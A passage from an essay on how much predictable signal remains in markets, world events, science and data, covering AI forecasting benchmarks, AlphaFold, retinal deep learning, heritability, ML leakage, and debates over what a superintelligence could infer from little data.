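French (2008), in *Presidential Address*, added up the fees, expenses and trading costs that people pay to invest in US shares, and subtracted what they would pay if everyone held the whole market. Between 1980 and 2006, the difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value each year. CBS News' *The Costs of Active Management* puts the difference at about $80 billion a year.

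French's figure measures spending on the search for signal. If firms kept entering until they only broke even, as in the example above, this spending would roughly equal what the research earned. But French thinks most active investors waste their money. *Pay to Play*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that he calls active investing a negative-sum game, because one investor's gain over the market is another's loss, and both pay the costs. In that case, investors as a group spend more on the search than they earn from it. A few very good investors could still earn far more than they spend, so the 0.67% doesn't limit what a single agent could make.

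The second attempt concerns signal that everyone already has. When the price of a share moves on one exchange, it will almost certainly move on the others, and the first trader to act on this profits from anyone whose offers are out of date. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied these races using 43 trading days of data from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The data included failed attempts to trade, which ordinary records leave out, so the losers could be identified as well as the winners. For the largest companies, there was about one race per minute in each company's shares. The races accounted for around 20% of trading volume and most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

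The average race was worth about half of the smallest possible price change. Extrapolating to the world's stock markets gives a total of about $5 billion a year, but that is a long extrapolation from 43 days in London. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. Understanding the economy better would hardly help a new competitor, because the prediction is trivial and the firm with the shortest cable and the fastest electronics wins.

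Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that Medallion, a hedge fund run by Renaissance Technologies, earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. The fund did this by combining many small advantages, and rivals have apparently failed to copy it despite strong incentives to do so.

The percentage makes the signal look larger than it is, because Medallion is small. Young and Calculated, a sponsored newsletter and so a weak source, puts the fund's capital at about $10 billion and reports that Renaissance pays out the profits every year to keep the fund from growing. At 66% a year, $10 billion would pass $100 trillion, roughly the value of all the world's listed shares, within 19 years, so the fund could not earn that return at every size. As a fund grows, its own trades move prices against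 it, just as the analyst's purchases did. Renaissance's larger funds have generally done less well. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that two of them returned 21.5% and 10.7% in 2016, a relatively slow year for Medallion, which returned 25% after higher fees.

A 66% return on $10 billion of capital is $6.6 billion a year. This figure is rough, because the fund was much smaller in its early years, when high returns were easier to earn. It is a lower bound on the market signal available to a very good competitor, and is less than a tenth of the $80 billion that French's investors spent looking. The three amounts don't add up to the total signal in markets, because they cover different years, partly overlap, and exclude errors that nobody has yet exploited.

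### Signal that nobody has enough data to learn

The best machine-learning models account for only 1–2% of the variance in US stock market returns a month ahead. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argue that at least 20% of the variance is predictable in principle. They calculate how much noise in the training data must reduce a model's accuracy, and correct for it.

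Suppose someone forecasts next month's return by averaging the last ten. Each of those returns contains noise, and each has a weight of 1/10 in the forecast. Together they add 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1 times the noise variance to the average squared error. Chen and colleagues call this sum of squared weights the limits-to-learning gap, *L*. If returns were pure noise, the forecast would do worse than always predicting zero, with an R² of −0.10. An R² of exactly zero would therefore be evidence of signal, because something must have made up for the damage done by the noise. In general,

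true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

For the ten-month average with a measured R² of zero, this gives a true R² of at least 0.1/1.1, or 9%. The gap grows with the number of predictors relative to the number of months, so a complicated model can have a negative measured R² and still imply that there is a lot to predict.

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to 14 monthly financial series from 1930 to 2020, which they turned into as many as 20,000 artificial predictors. They fitted the models to data from before 1990 and tested them on later data. For market returns, the measured R² was negative, but the corrected figure was at least 20%. By their formula, someone who knew the true pattern could then earn an annual return about 1.7 times its volatility just by timing the market, which is several times the ratio that people have earned by holding it.

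A claim this large needs evidence beyond the formula, whose proof assumes that the noise has the same variance every month. Market volatility actually comes in bursts. Chen and colleagues adjusted the data for recent volatility, and in simulations with such bursts their lower bound stayed below the true value once they allowed for sampling error. Real data also gave the formula some support, as more complex models found signal in several of the series for which it gives a high lower bound. For changes in the Treasury bill rate, for example, the formula implied an R² of at least 10%, and the best of these models achieved 10%. But nobody has come close to 20% for market returns. Kelly works for the investment firm AQR and Malamud advises it, so independent checks would be especially useful.

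Even if the 20% is right, it applies to someone who already knows the pattern. Chen and colleagues show that, in one standard setting, the simple method they used is optimal, so no other method could learn more from the same data, however intelligent its user. This limit is the same learning error that held back the Fragile Families teams, and it would also explain why competitors have left so much signal unused. To do better, a superintelligence would have to find other data, or understand the economy well enough to narrow down the possible patterns before looking at the returns.

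### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and new laws lack a price history as long as the stock market's, and most of the evidence on their predictability comes from forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for two decades and reported that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. In a later tournament funded by US intelligence agencies, his team identified a small group of volunteers, the superforecasters, who did much better than the rest.

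According to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore much less accurate than is possible, and superforecasters may be too. Tournaments provide little evidence about events decades away, because few of their questions take that long to resolve.

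Ville Satopää and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, used data from the same tournament to separate forecasting errors caused by bias, noise and missing information. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is scatter unrelated to the outcome, as when someone gives the same question 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. They found that training people in probability, putting them in teams and selecting the most talented all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise. So some of the gains came from making better use of signal that forecasters already had.

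AI forecasters are noisy as well. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested one that searched the news and then estimated probabilities using GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model from late 2025. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Averaging ten runs on each question improved the forecaster's score by 6.6%.

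Yuan and colleagues gained more by looking for contradictions. A candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, but a model that answers the two questions separately may give the larger margin a higher probability. For each question, they had GPT-5.1 forecast related questions too. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and their reasoning and produce a more consistent set. This cut the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The improvement fell to 2.7% when the smaller model was given only the probabilities. Some of the gain may have come from new information, since GPT-5.1 also searched the news for the related questions. Either way, a forecaster with the same tools could do much better than the original forecasts.

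### AI forecasters in late 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. The table shows the results that Wilson (2026) reports for Metaculus in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
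| --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots fell further behind until mid-2025 and then almost caught up within a year. The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. In September, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, and other AIs came second and fifth.

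The other main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It takes questions from prediction markets and from regularly updated datasets. Its main safeguard, described in *ForecastBench* (2024), is that every question is still unresolved when forecasters answer it, so no model can have read the answer. Many earlier claims that AI matched superforecasters relied on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes such claims as unreliable because information about the outcome often leaks into the test.

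In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026 the institute had announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so new AI systems are compared with people who stopped competing two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem by using new human forecasts each season.

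ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price for prediction-market questions, so a model can score well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August had done worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, though one AI system and the superforecasters came close. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed paper from a little-known group, reports that leading models add almost no information to the price and that two years of progress haven't changed this. It finds that superforecasters did add information, but only one round of human forecasts was available.

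Yet some people who bet with AI systems have made money. The Hindustan Times article reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on $100,000 invested in the prediction market Kalshi, and that a developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. FutureSearch's gain is too small and the period too short to show much. The developer's money grew about 55,000-fold. If Kalshi's prices were exactly right, no strategy would have more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this. Prediction markets have millions of users, so if all of them gambled that aggressively, a few dozen could do it by luck. Few do, so it probably took some skill, although the story spread only because the bets succeeded.

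These profits can be consistent with the ForecastBench results, because a benchmark scores a forecaster on every question, while a trader can bet only where the price looks wrong. An AI could therefore have no advantage on average and still make money, at least until others use similar systems. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen predicts that AI systems will soon dominate these markets and leave ordinary traders unable to profit. He has a commercial interest in this prediction, but Grossman and Stiglitz's argument suggests something similar: as AI makes research cheaper, prices should become more accurate and each competitor's advantage should shrink.

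### Would equal scores mean a ceiling?

AI systems and the best human forecasters now perform about equally well on standard questions. Both may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict, or AI may be on its way past human performance and only temporarily level with it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* presents Daniel Reeves's case for the first explanation. Reeves co-authored a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues, in which the typical error of prediction markets was only 3–6% lower than that of simple statistical models. If a crowd of motivated bettors can barely improve on a model based on the teams' records and which side is at home, perhaps little else is predictable.

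The blog's author, Scott Alexander, replies that sport is unusually hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a contest with a known winner. The best sports forecasts improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, where many questions are about politics, improve on it by 0.13. This shows that a ceiling on forecasting accuracy in sport doesn't carry over to politics. It doesn't show how high the ceiling for politics is, because many political questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

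Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. He estimates how far by assuming that the next advance will be as large as some earlier one. Two of these comparisons give scores of 56 and 65, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and someone with perfect foresight 100. He admits that the method isn't convincing. The size of an earlier advance is weak evidence of how much signal remains.

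Equal scores for AI and human forecasters are also weak evidence because both rely on much of the same information, such as news and market prices. Both will miss whatever these sources leave out, much as the Fragile Families teams may all have missed the same patterns. The scores may also be equal only because AI is passing human forecasters as it improves. Chess programs equalled the best human players in the 1990s and kept improving.

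Comparing individual forecasts tells us more than comparing average scores. Suppose an AI gives an event probability *p*, a person gives it *q*, and the outcome *y* is 1 or 0. The squared error of their average is

((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)²

The last term is the benefit of averaging, and it depends only on how much the two forecasts differ. If both have a Brier score of 0.10 but typically differ by 20 percentage points, their average scores 0.10 − 0.04/4 = 0.09. The average beats both forecasts without any new research, so neither was as accurate as their combined information allowed. The same formula explains why averaging ten runs helped GPT-5.1. If the two forecasts were nearly always the same, this test would find no room for improvement, but both could still be making the same mistakes.

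Current AI systems also seem to have room to improve. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, notes that some can't open web pages that people read easily, and that they sometimes misapply probability. They have also proved themselves mainly on simple questions about whether something will happen, but decisions often depend on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, about a year earlier AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, and experts believe they are still behind the best superforecasters.

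If models and data improved for several years but the bots' scores on new questions of the same difficulty did not, that would be stronger evidence of a ceiling. The 2026 scores can't provide that evidence, because the bots were far behind only a year earlier.

### Fallible opponents

In a game like tic-tac-toe or chess, perfect play guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. No one can do better than that against a perfect opponent, but they may against one who makes mistakes.

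Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A player who chooses at random with equal probabilities breaks even on average against everyone, and no strategy can beat that player on average. But suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The opponent's habit is the signal, and a player who keeps choosing at random gains nothing from it. Always playing paper is risky, though, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

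Sometimes there is no such risk. Tic-tac-toe appeared earlier as Hutter's example of a game that people already play optimally. The first player can start in a corner or in the centre, and either leads to a draw if both sides then play perfectly. After a corner opening, however, seven of the eight replies, all but the centre, let the first player force a win. After a centre opening, only four of the eight do. Against a beginner who replies at random, the corner opening therefore creates a winning position 88% of the time and the centre opening 50%. Both openings are optimal in the usual sense, but a player who knows something about the opponent can choose between them.

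Chess at odds, where the stronger side starts without a pawn or piece, shows how far a stronger player can exploit an opponent's mistakes. Strong players consider an extra knight easily enough to win with perfect play, so an engine that starts without one can succeed only if its opponent makes mistakes. In 2016 the engine Komodo narrowly beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2½–1½ with smaller handicaps such as a missing pawn. But in 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when the engine started each game without a knight.

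An ordinary chess engine is poorly suited to games at odds, where it starts with fewer pieces, because it assumes that its opponent will find the best replies. Without a knight, it rates every move as losing, so its ratings give it little basis for choosing moves that people find hard to answer. Developers of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, later trained special versions for these games that avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated. These versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games when starting without a knight, and they beat many good amateurs when starting without a queen. Fast games favour the engine because people make more mistakes when they have less time.

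Much of the gap between Komodo's defeat and Leela's victories comes from predicting which positions people will misplay. The gap has little to do with perfect play, since both engines start from positions that a perfect opponent would win. Calculating the best possible result against perfect play would therefore badly underestimate what an engine can achieve against a person.

In a negotiation or a war, the other side's mistakes could give an even larger advantage, because people rarely negotiate or fight as well as grandmasters play chess. But those mistakes are harder to learn to predict. A chess program can practise against itself millions of times and study billions of recorded human games, all played under the same rules. Negotiators keep few complete records, and their opponents can change the rules or walk away.

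## Checking for signal that nobody has found yet

When results stop improving, as in the contests described earlier, forecasters may have reached the ceiling or may all be missing the same thing. To learn more, a team can add a weak artificial pattern to its data and check whether its methods find it. If the methods miss it, they would also have missed a natural pattern of that kind. Even if they find it, the data might still contain a very different pattern. A better check is an estimate of the ceiling that doesn't depend on anyone's predictions, but few fields have one.

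### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme can refold by itself in a test tube, so its amino acid sequence must contain enough information to determine its shape. But nobody could work out the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, because there were far too many possible shapes to try them all, and physical simulations were too slow and inaccurate.

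Since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked teams to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein chain that a prediction puts in the right place. For the hardest proteins, which don't resemble any known structure, the best team's typical score stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, then scored nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020. The earlier scores were therefore well below the limit of what could be predicted, though someone could easily have mistaken them for that limit.

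Much of the signal came from related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one may damage the protein unless a mutation in the other compensates for it. Positions that tend to change together are therefore likely to be close together in the folded protein. Biologists knew this in the 1990s, but their early methods produced false links, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together even when they don't touch. Around 2010, researchers found statistical methods that removed many of these false links, and AlphaFold later learned to use the same kind of data much better.

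Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report that AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. When they removed two huge new collections of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater, its average score fell by only 6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of information that other teams could also have used.

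### Retinal photographs

Eye doctors have studied photographs of the retina for decades without noticing that they show a patient's sex. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists who try to tell do no better than chance. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network that could tell with an AUC of 0.97. This means that if we pick a man and a woman at random, the network rates the man's photograph as more likely to be a man's 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years.

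Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Others have since found the same signal, though usually a weaker one. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) used photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) used photographs and three-dimensional scans from a varied group of hospital patients in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an attempt to predict sex from features that people can name and measure, such as the shape of the optic disc, the angles of blood vessels and the colour of the retina.

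| Data | AUC for sex |
| --- | --- |
| Photographs, Poplin and colleagues | 0.97 |
| Photographs, Korot and colleagues | 0.93 |
| Photographs of hospital patients, Munk and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Three-dimensional scans, Munk and colleagues | 0.90 |
| Named features, young adults | 0.78 |

The scans did better than the photographs because an instrument that captures more information raises the bound on prediction. The result for named features shows that people could have found part of the signal without a neural network. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* notes that researchers still don't know exactly which features the networks use.

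Korot and colleagues' model was right 86.5% of the time on UK Biobank photographs but 78.6% on photographs from a different hospital. Accuracy dropped to 69.4% in eyes with disease at the centre of the retina. So the signal is real, but its size depends on whose eyes are in the photographs.

Doctors had little reason to look for this signal, because a patient's sex is already in the medical record. The retinal case is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaFold that experts miss signal when they search hard for it. A newly found signal may also overlap with what people already know. Poplin and colleagues predicted heart attacks, strokes and similar events from the photographs with an AUC of 0.70. But adding the photographs to five ordinary risk factors, including age and blood pressure, raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.73.

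### Features that people don't perceive

Neural networks can also use patterns in everyday photographs that people can't see. Changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a network mistake a dog for a frog. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and many regarded them as simple malfunctions.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the changes contain real information. They took a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories and altered each training picture until a network mistook it for the next category on the list, then labelled it as that category. To a person, every label was wrong, with every dog labelled a frog, for example. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

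The new network was right 44% of the time. Guessing would have scored 10%, and a network that had learned only what people see would have scored close to zero, because it would have labelled dogs as frogs. The new network must therefore have learned faint patterns that are correlated with each category. Later work showed that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns, so this is only a partial explanation of them.

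These patterns are also fragile, since a tiny change to the pixels can reverse what they indicate. They may help an agent sort unaltered photographs, but an opponent who knows about the patterns can use them to fool the agent.

### Height and DNA

For height, researchers estimated the ceiling before they could predict much. Identical twins share all their DNA, while other twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose the heights of identical twins have a correlation of 0.9 and those of other twins a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the difference gives an estimate of the share of variation due to DNA:

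2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8

This share is the heritability of height. It is also the highest R² anyone could reach from DNA alone, provided that the effects of different genes simply add up and identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins.

By 2010 geneticists had found about 180 places in the genome that affect height, but together these accounted for only about 10% of the variation, much less than twin studies had implied. Either the twin studies were wrong, or the rest of the signal was spread over a huge number of variants with tiny effects. *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height* (Yang et al., 2010) tested the second explanation by checking, among thousands of unrelated people, whether pairs with slightly more DNA in common were also slightly closer in height. It estimated that common variants account for 45% of the variation,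 without having to identify the variants responsible.

| Estimate for height | Share of variation |
| --- | --- |
| Ceiling from twins and other relatives | about 80% |
| Variants identified by 2010 | 10% |
| All common variants, estimated in 2010 | 45% |
| Variants identified by 2022 | 40% |
| Whole genomes, estimated in 2022 | 68% |

The 40% comes from a study of 5.4 million people by Yengo and colleagues, which identified about 12,000 variants. That figure applies to people of European ancestry, who made up most of the sample. The same variants accounted for only 10–20% of the variation in other groups. The 68% has a standard error of 10 points and includes the effects of rare variants that earlier studies had missed.

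The latest results come from *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein et al., 2025), which analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people. Across 34 traits, the genomes accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from studies of relatives. For 15 traits, the genome-based and family-based estimates did not differ significantly.

These whole-genome figures measure how much signal the DNA contains, and predictions don't yet capture all of it. If adults' heights typically differ from the average for their sex by 7 cm, an R² of 0.4 reduces the typical error to 5.4 cm, and an R² of 0.8 would reduce it to 3.1 cm.

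Geneticists knew from the ceiling on predicting height that larger samples were worth paying for. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had no way of knowing whether the same was true for them. But the ceiling applies only to predictions from DNA within one population at one time. Average height in many European countries has risen by about 10 cm since the nineteenth century, mostly because of better food and health. For traits such as educational success, ceilings estimated from relatives can also be too high, because relatives share environments as well as genes.

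### Signal that isn't there

Searching harder also turns up more false signal. The most common cause in machine learning is leakage, which happens when a model gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan looked closely at predictions of civil war, where several studies had claimed that complex models did much better than simple regressions. One of these studies had filled gaps in its test data using information about where wars broke out, so the filled-in numbers contained hints of the answer. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors like this, the complex models did hardly any better than the simple regressions.

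Sometimes the false signal is in the images themselves. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the others. The network could identify where an X-ray came from almost perfectly, and that information alone was enough to predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.86. Its accuracy on a mixture of these X-rays was therefore weak evidence of how well it recognised the disease.

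If people test many ideas, some will look predictive by chance. Of 1,000 worthless predictors, about 50 will pass a test that lets 5% through by luck. Before large genetic samples existed, hundreds of papers linked a few plausible genes to depression. Border and colleagues (2019) checked 18 of the most studied ones in samples of up to 443,264 people and found that they were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

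Researchers can detect some false signal by shuffling the outcomes at random and repeating the whole analysis. Any accuracy above chance that remains must be false. This catches lucky selection and many kinds of leakage, but not the problem with the X-rays, because shuffling also breaks the link between hospitals and pneumonia. To find that problem, researchers have to test the finished model somewhere else, as Korot and colleagues did.

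### How much can a few pictures reveal?

AlphaFold learned from a huge amount of data, but some people expect a superintelligence to discover a great deal from very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) argues for this with a story. The stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit per second, and after about a month and a half the bits make up a picture of some 4 million bits. People with an average IQ of 140 spend ten years analysing each picture. They work out from the first that it may show objects in a five-dimensional space. The second shows that the objects move, and the third leads them to revise their laws of motion.

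The senders, who think far more slowly, don't realise how much people have learned. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this theoretical limit is very loose, since 20 well-chosen bits could be enough to pick out one theory from about a million, and a webcam frame has millions of bits.

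The physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. The first few frames reveal a lot, such as the existence of solid objects that can move, but later ones mostly repeat the same information. Three frames give two speeds and one acceleration, so checking that the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame.

A falling apple doesn't show that masses attract each other, either. The ground might push or pull everything in the same way, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Two apples side by side do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, each moves about a nanometre in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure for this distance is about ten times too small.) A light breeze would push them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind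 of attraction in 1798 with heavy lead balls and a delicate balance shielded from air currents.

We can estimate how little the video says about Newton and Einstein. At the Earth's surface, the effects of general relativity are less than a billionth of the effects of ordinary gravity. After an apple has fallen one metre, the two theories therefore disagree about its position by at most about 0.7 nanometres. If the camera locates the apple to within a millimetre, each frame provides at most

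(0.7 × 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³)² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ bits

of evidence for one theory over the other. A single bit would take about 3 trillion frames, or 3,000 years of video at 30 frames per second. Even that is optimistic, because a slightly different value for the Earth's mass would hide most of the difference. After three frames, the superintelligence's relative confidence in the two theories would be almost exactly what it was before it saw anything.

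Titotal illustrates this with a picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without gravity in the code. No analysis of those pictures could establish how gravity works.

This refutes the idea that a few frames could confirm general relativity, but Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would consider it, which seems more plausible. The accelerating spaceship, which titotal presents as a rival explanation, is close to the idea that led Einstein to his theory, that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. A mind that had listed both Newtonian gravity and general relativity would also know what to measure next, such as the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, where the two theories differ by about 43 arcseconds per century.

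Titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more data than a couple of frames. Such an AI might also run its own experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests whether AI models can discover the laws of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics by proposing experiments and receiving the results. The best models found the correct explanation for about half of the worlds within five attempts. A simulator returns clean results almost at once, which real laboratories rarely do.

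### Could a model trained on old books discover relativity?

Some researchers doubt that today's AI systems could come up with a theory like relativity even with the right data. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mostly from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause, so they may be able to recombine those concepts but not invent new ones. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a modern model could reason its way to general relativity if it were trained on just as much text, but text containing only the scientific knowledge from before Newton.

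They are probably right, but this would be weak evidence for an abstraction barrier. The texts would lack the precise measurements of Mercury and of light that later separated Einstein's theory from Newton's, so a brilliant human reader would also fail. Newton's own theory is a fairer test, because he derived it largely from observations and laws that Galileo and Kepler had published.

Several groups have started to build models for tests like this. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. *Introducing talkie* suggests that such models could be tested on inventions made after their training data ends, such as a helicopter patented in 1935. It cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as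 Einstein did in 1915.

Leakage is a serious problem here too. Telling a modern model to ignore what it has learned doesn't work reliably, and a modern program that transcribes old books can insert modern facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 dated events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its training data should have ended, modern text has probably got into that data.

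The choice of test questions can also give away the answer. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on text from before 1900 and then rewarded for explaining experimental results that contradict the physics of that time, such as the photoelectric effect. Its developer already knew which experiments would matter, whereas physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles, most of which had ordinary explanations.

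Einstein's case may be harder than this. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) contrasts him with Max Planck, who introduced energy quanta in 1900 because the existing theory failed to explain measurements of radiation. It summarises Tom Zahavy's argument that Newton's theory faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began, so Einstein's new idea can't have come from compressing data. The data did contain some signal, though. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, but many blamed an undiscovered planet. If a model reached relativity from the texts of 1911, without hints or leaks of later work, that would be strong evidence against an abstraction barrier. If a model as small as Talkie failed, we would learn little about much larger ones.

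### Has humanity already found most of it?

Sotala cites Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence, who argue that the world's complexity limits the value of extra intelligence. They say that an agent that tries to consider many more possibilities soon needs exponentially more resources and gains little from them. Others reply that the same argument would have applied equally to people a few centuries ago, who went on to discover electricity, vaccines and genetics. Anyone who argues that little regularity remains has to explain why discovery should stop near the present level.

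The strongest support for the sceptics is that discoveries require more and more research effort. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The world may be running out of regularities, or plenty may remain that are harder to find. Genewein and colleagues also note that a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks by giving them more computers. This could help a lot if finding the remaining regularities mainly takes more thought, but it would help much less if it takes slow or expensive experiments.

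Recent results show that a great deal was left to find in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that computers can check. Mathematicians already had the axioms and needed no new observations, so these results don't indicate how much signal remains in medicine or politics, where the data may not contain the answer.

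AlphaFold and the retinal photographs are also a biased sample, because successful searches for hidden signal get more attention than unsuccessful ones. The Fragile Families Challenge and the contest to predict births suggest that unsuccessful searches are common.

The Good–Turing estimate is a statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 50/1,000, or 5%. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models. The researchers trained models on materials science and genetics data with different proportions of facts that appear only once. Models trained on more of these facts made more discoveries, defined as correct answers that scientists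 published only after the models' knowledge cutoff.

They also show that such models have to make false claims along with the true ones. If each plausible new idea has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will average one error for every discovery. Someone has to test the ideas, so the cost of experiments still limits how fast knowledge grows.

The Good–Turing estimate works only for the kinds of discoveries people are already making. A birdwatcher who never goes out at night will underestimate the number of owls, and physicists in 1850 couldn't have used it to predict quantum mechanics.

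The overlap between independent searches provides another estimate of how many regularities a field contains. Suppose two research groups that don't communicate each find 100 regularities in the same field. If 50 are the same, the field contains about 100 × 100/50 = 200. If only 5 are the same, it contains about 2,000. Both figures are likely to be too low, because both groups will tend to find the easy ones. AI systems make this test more practical, since researchers can run many separate searches on the same data, but the findings of systems with similar training will overlap more than those of independent groups.

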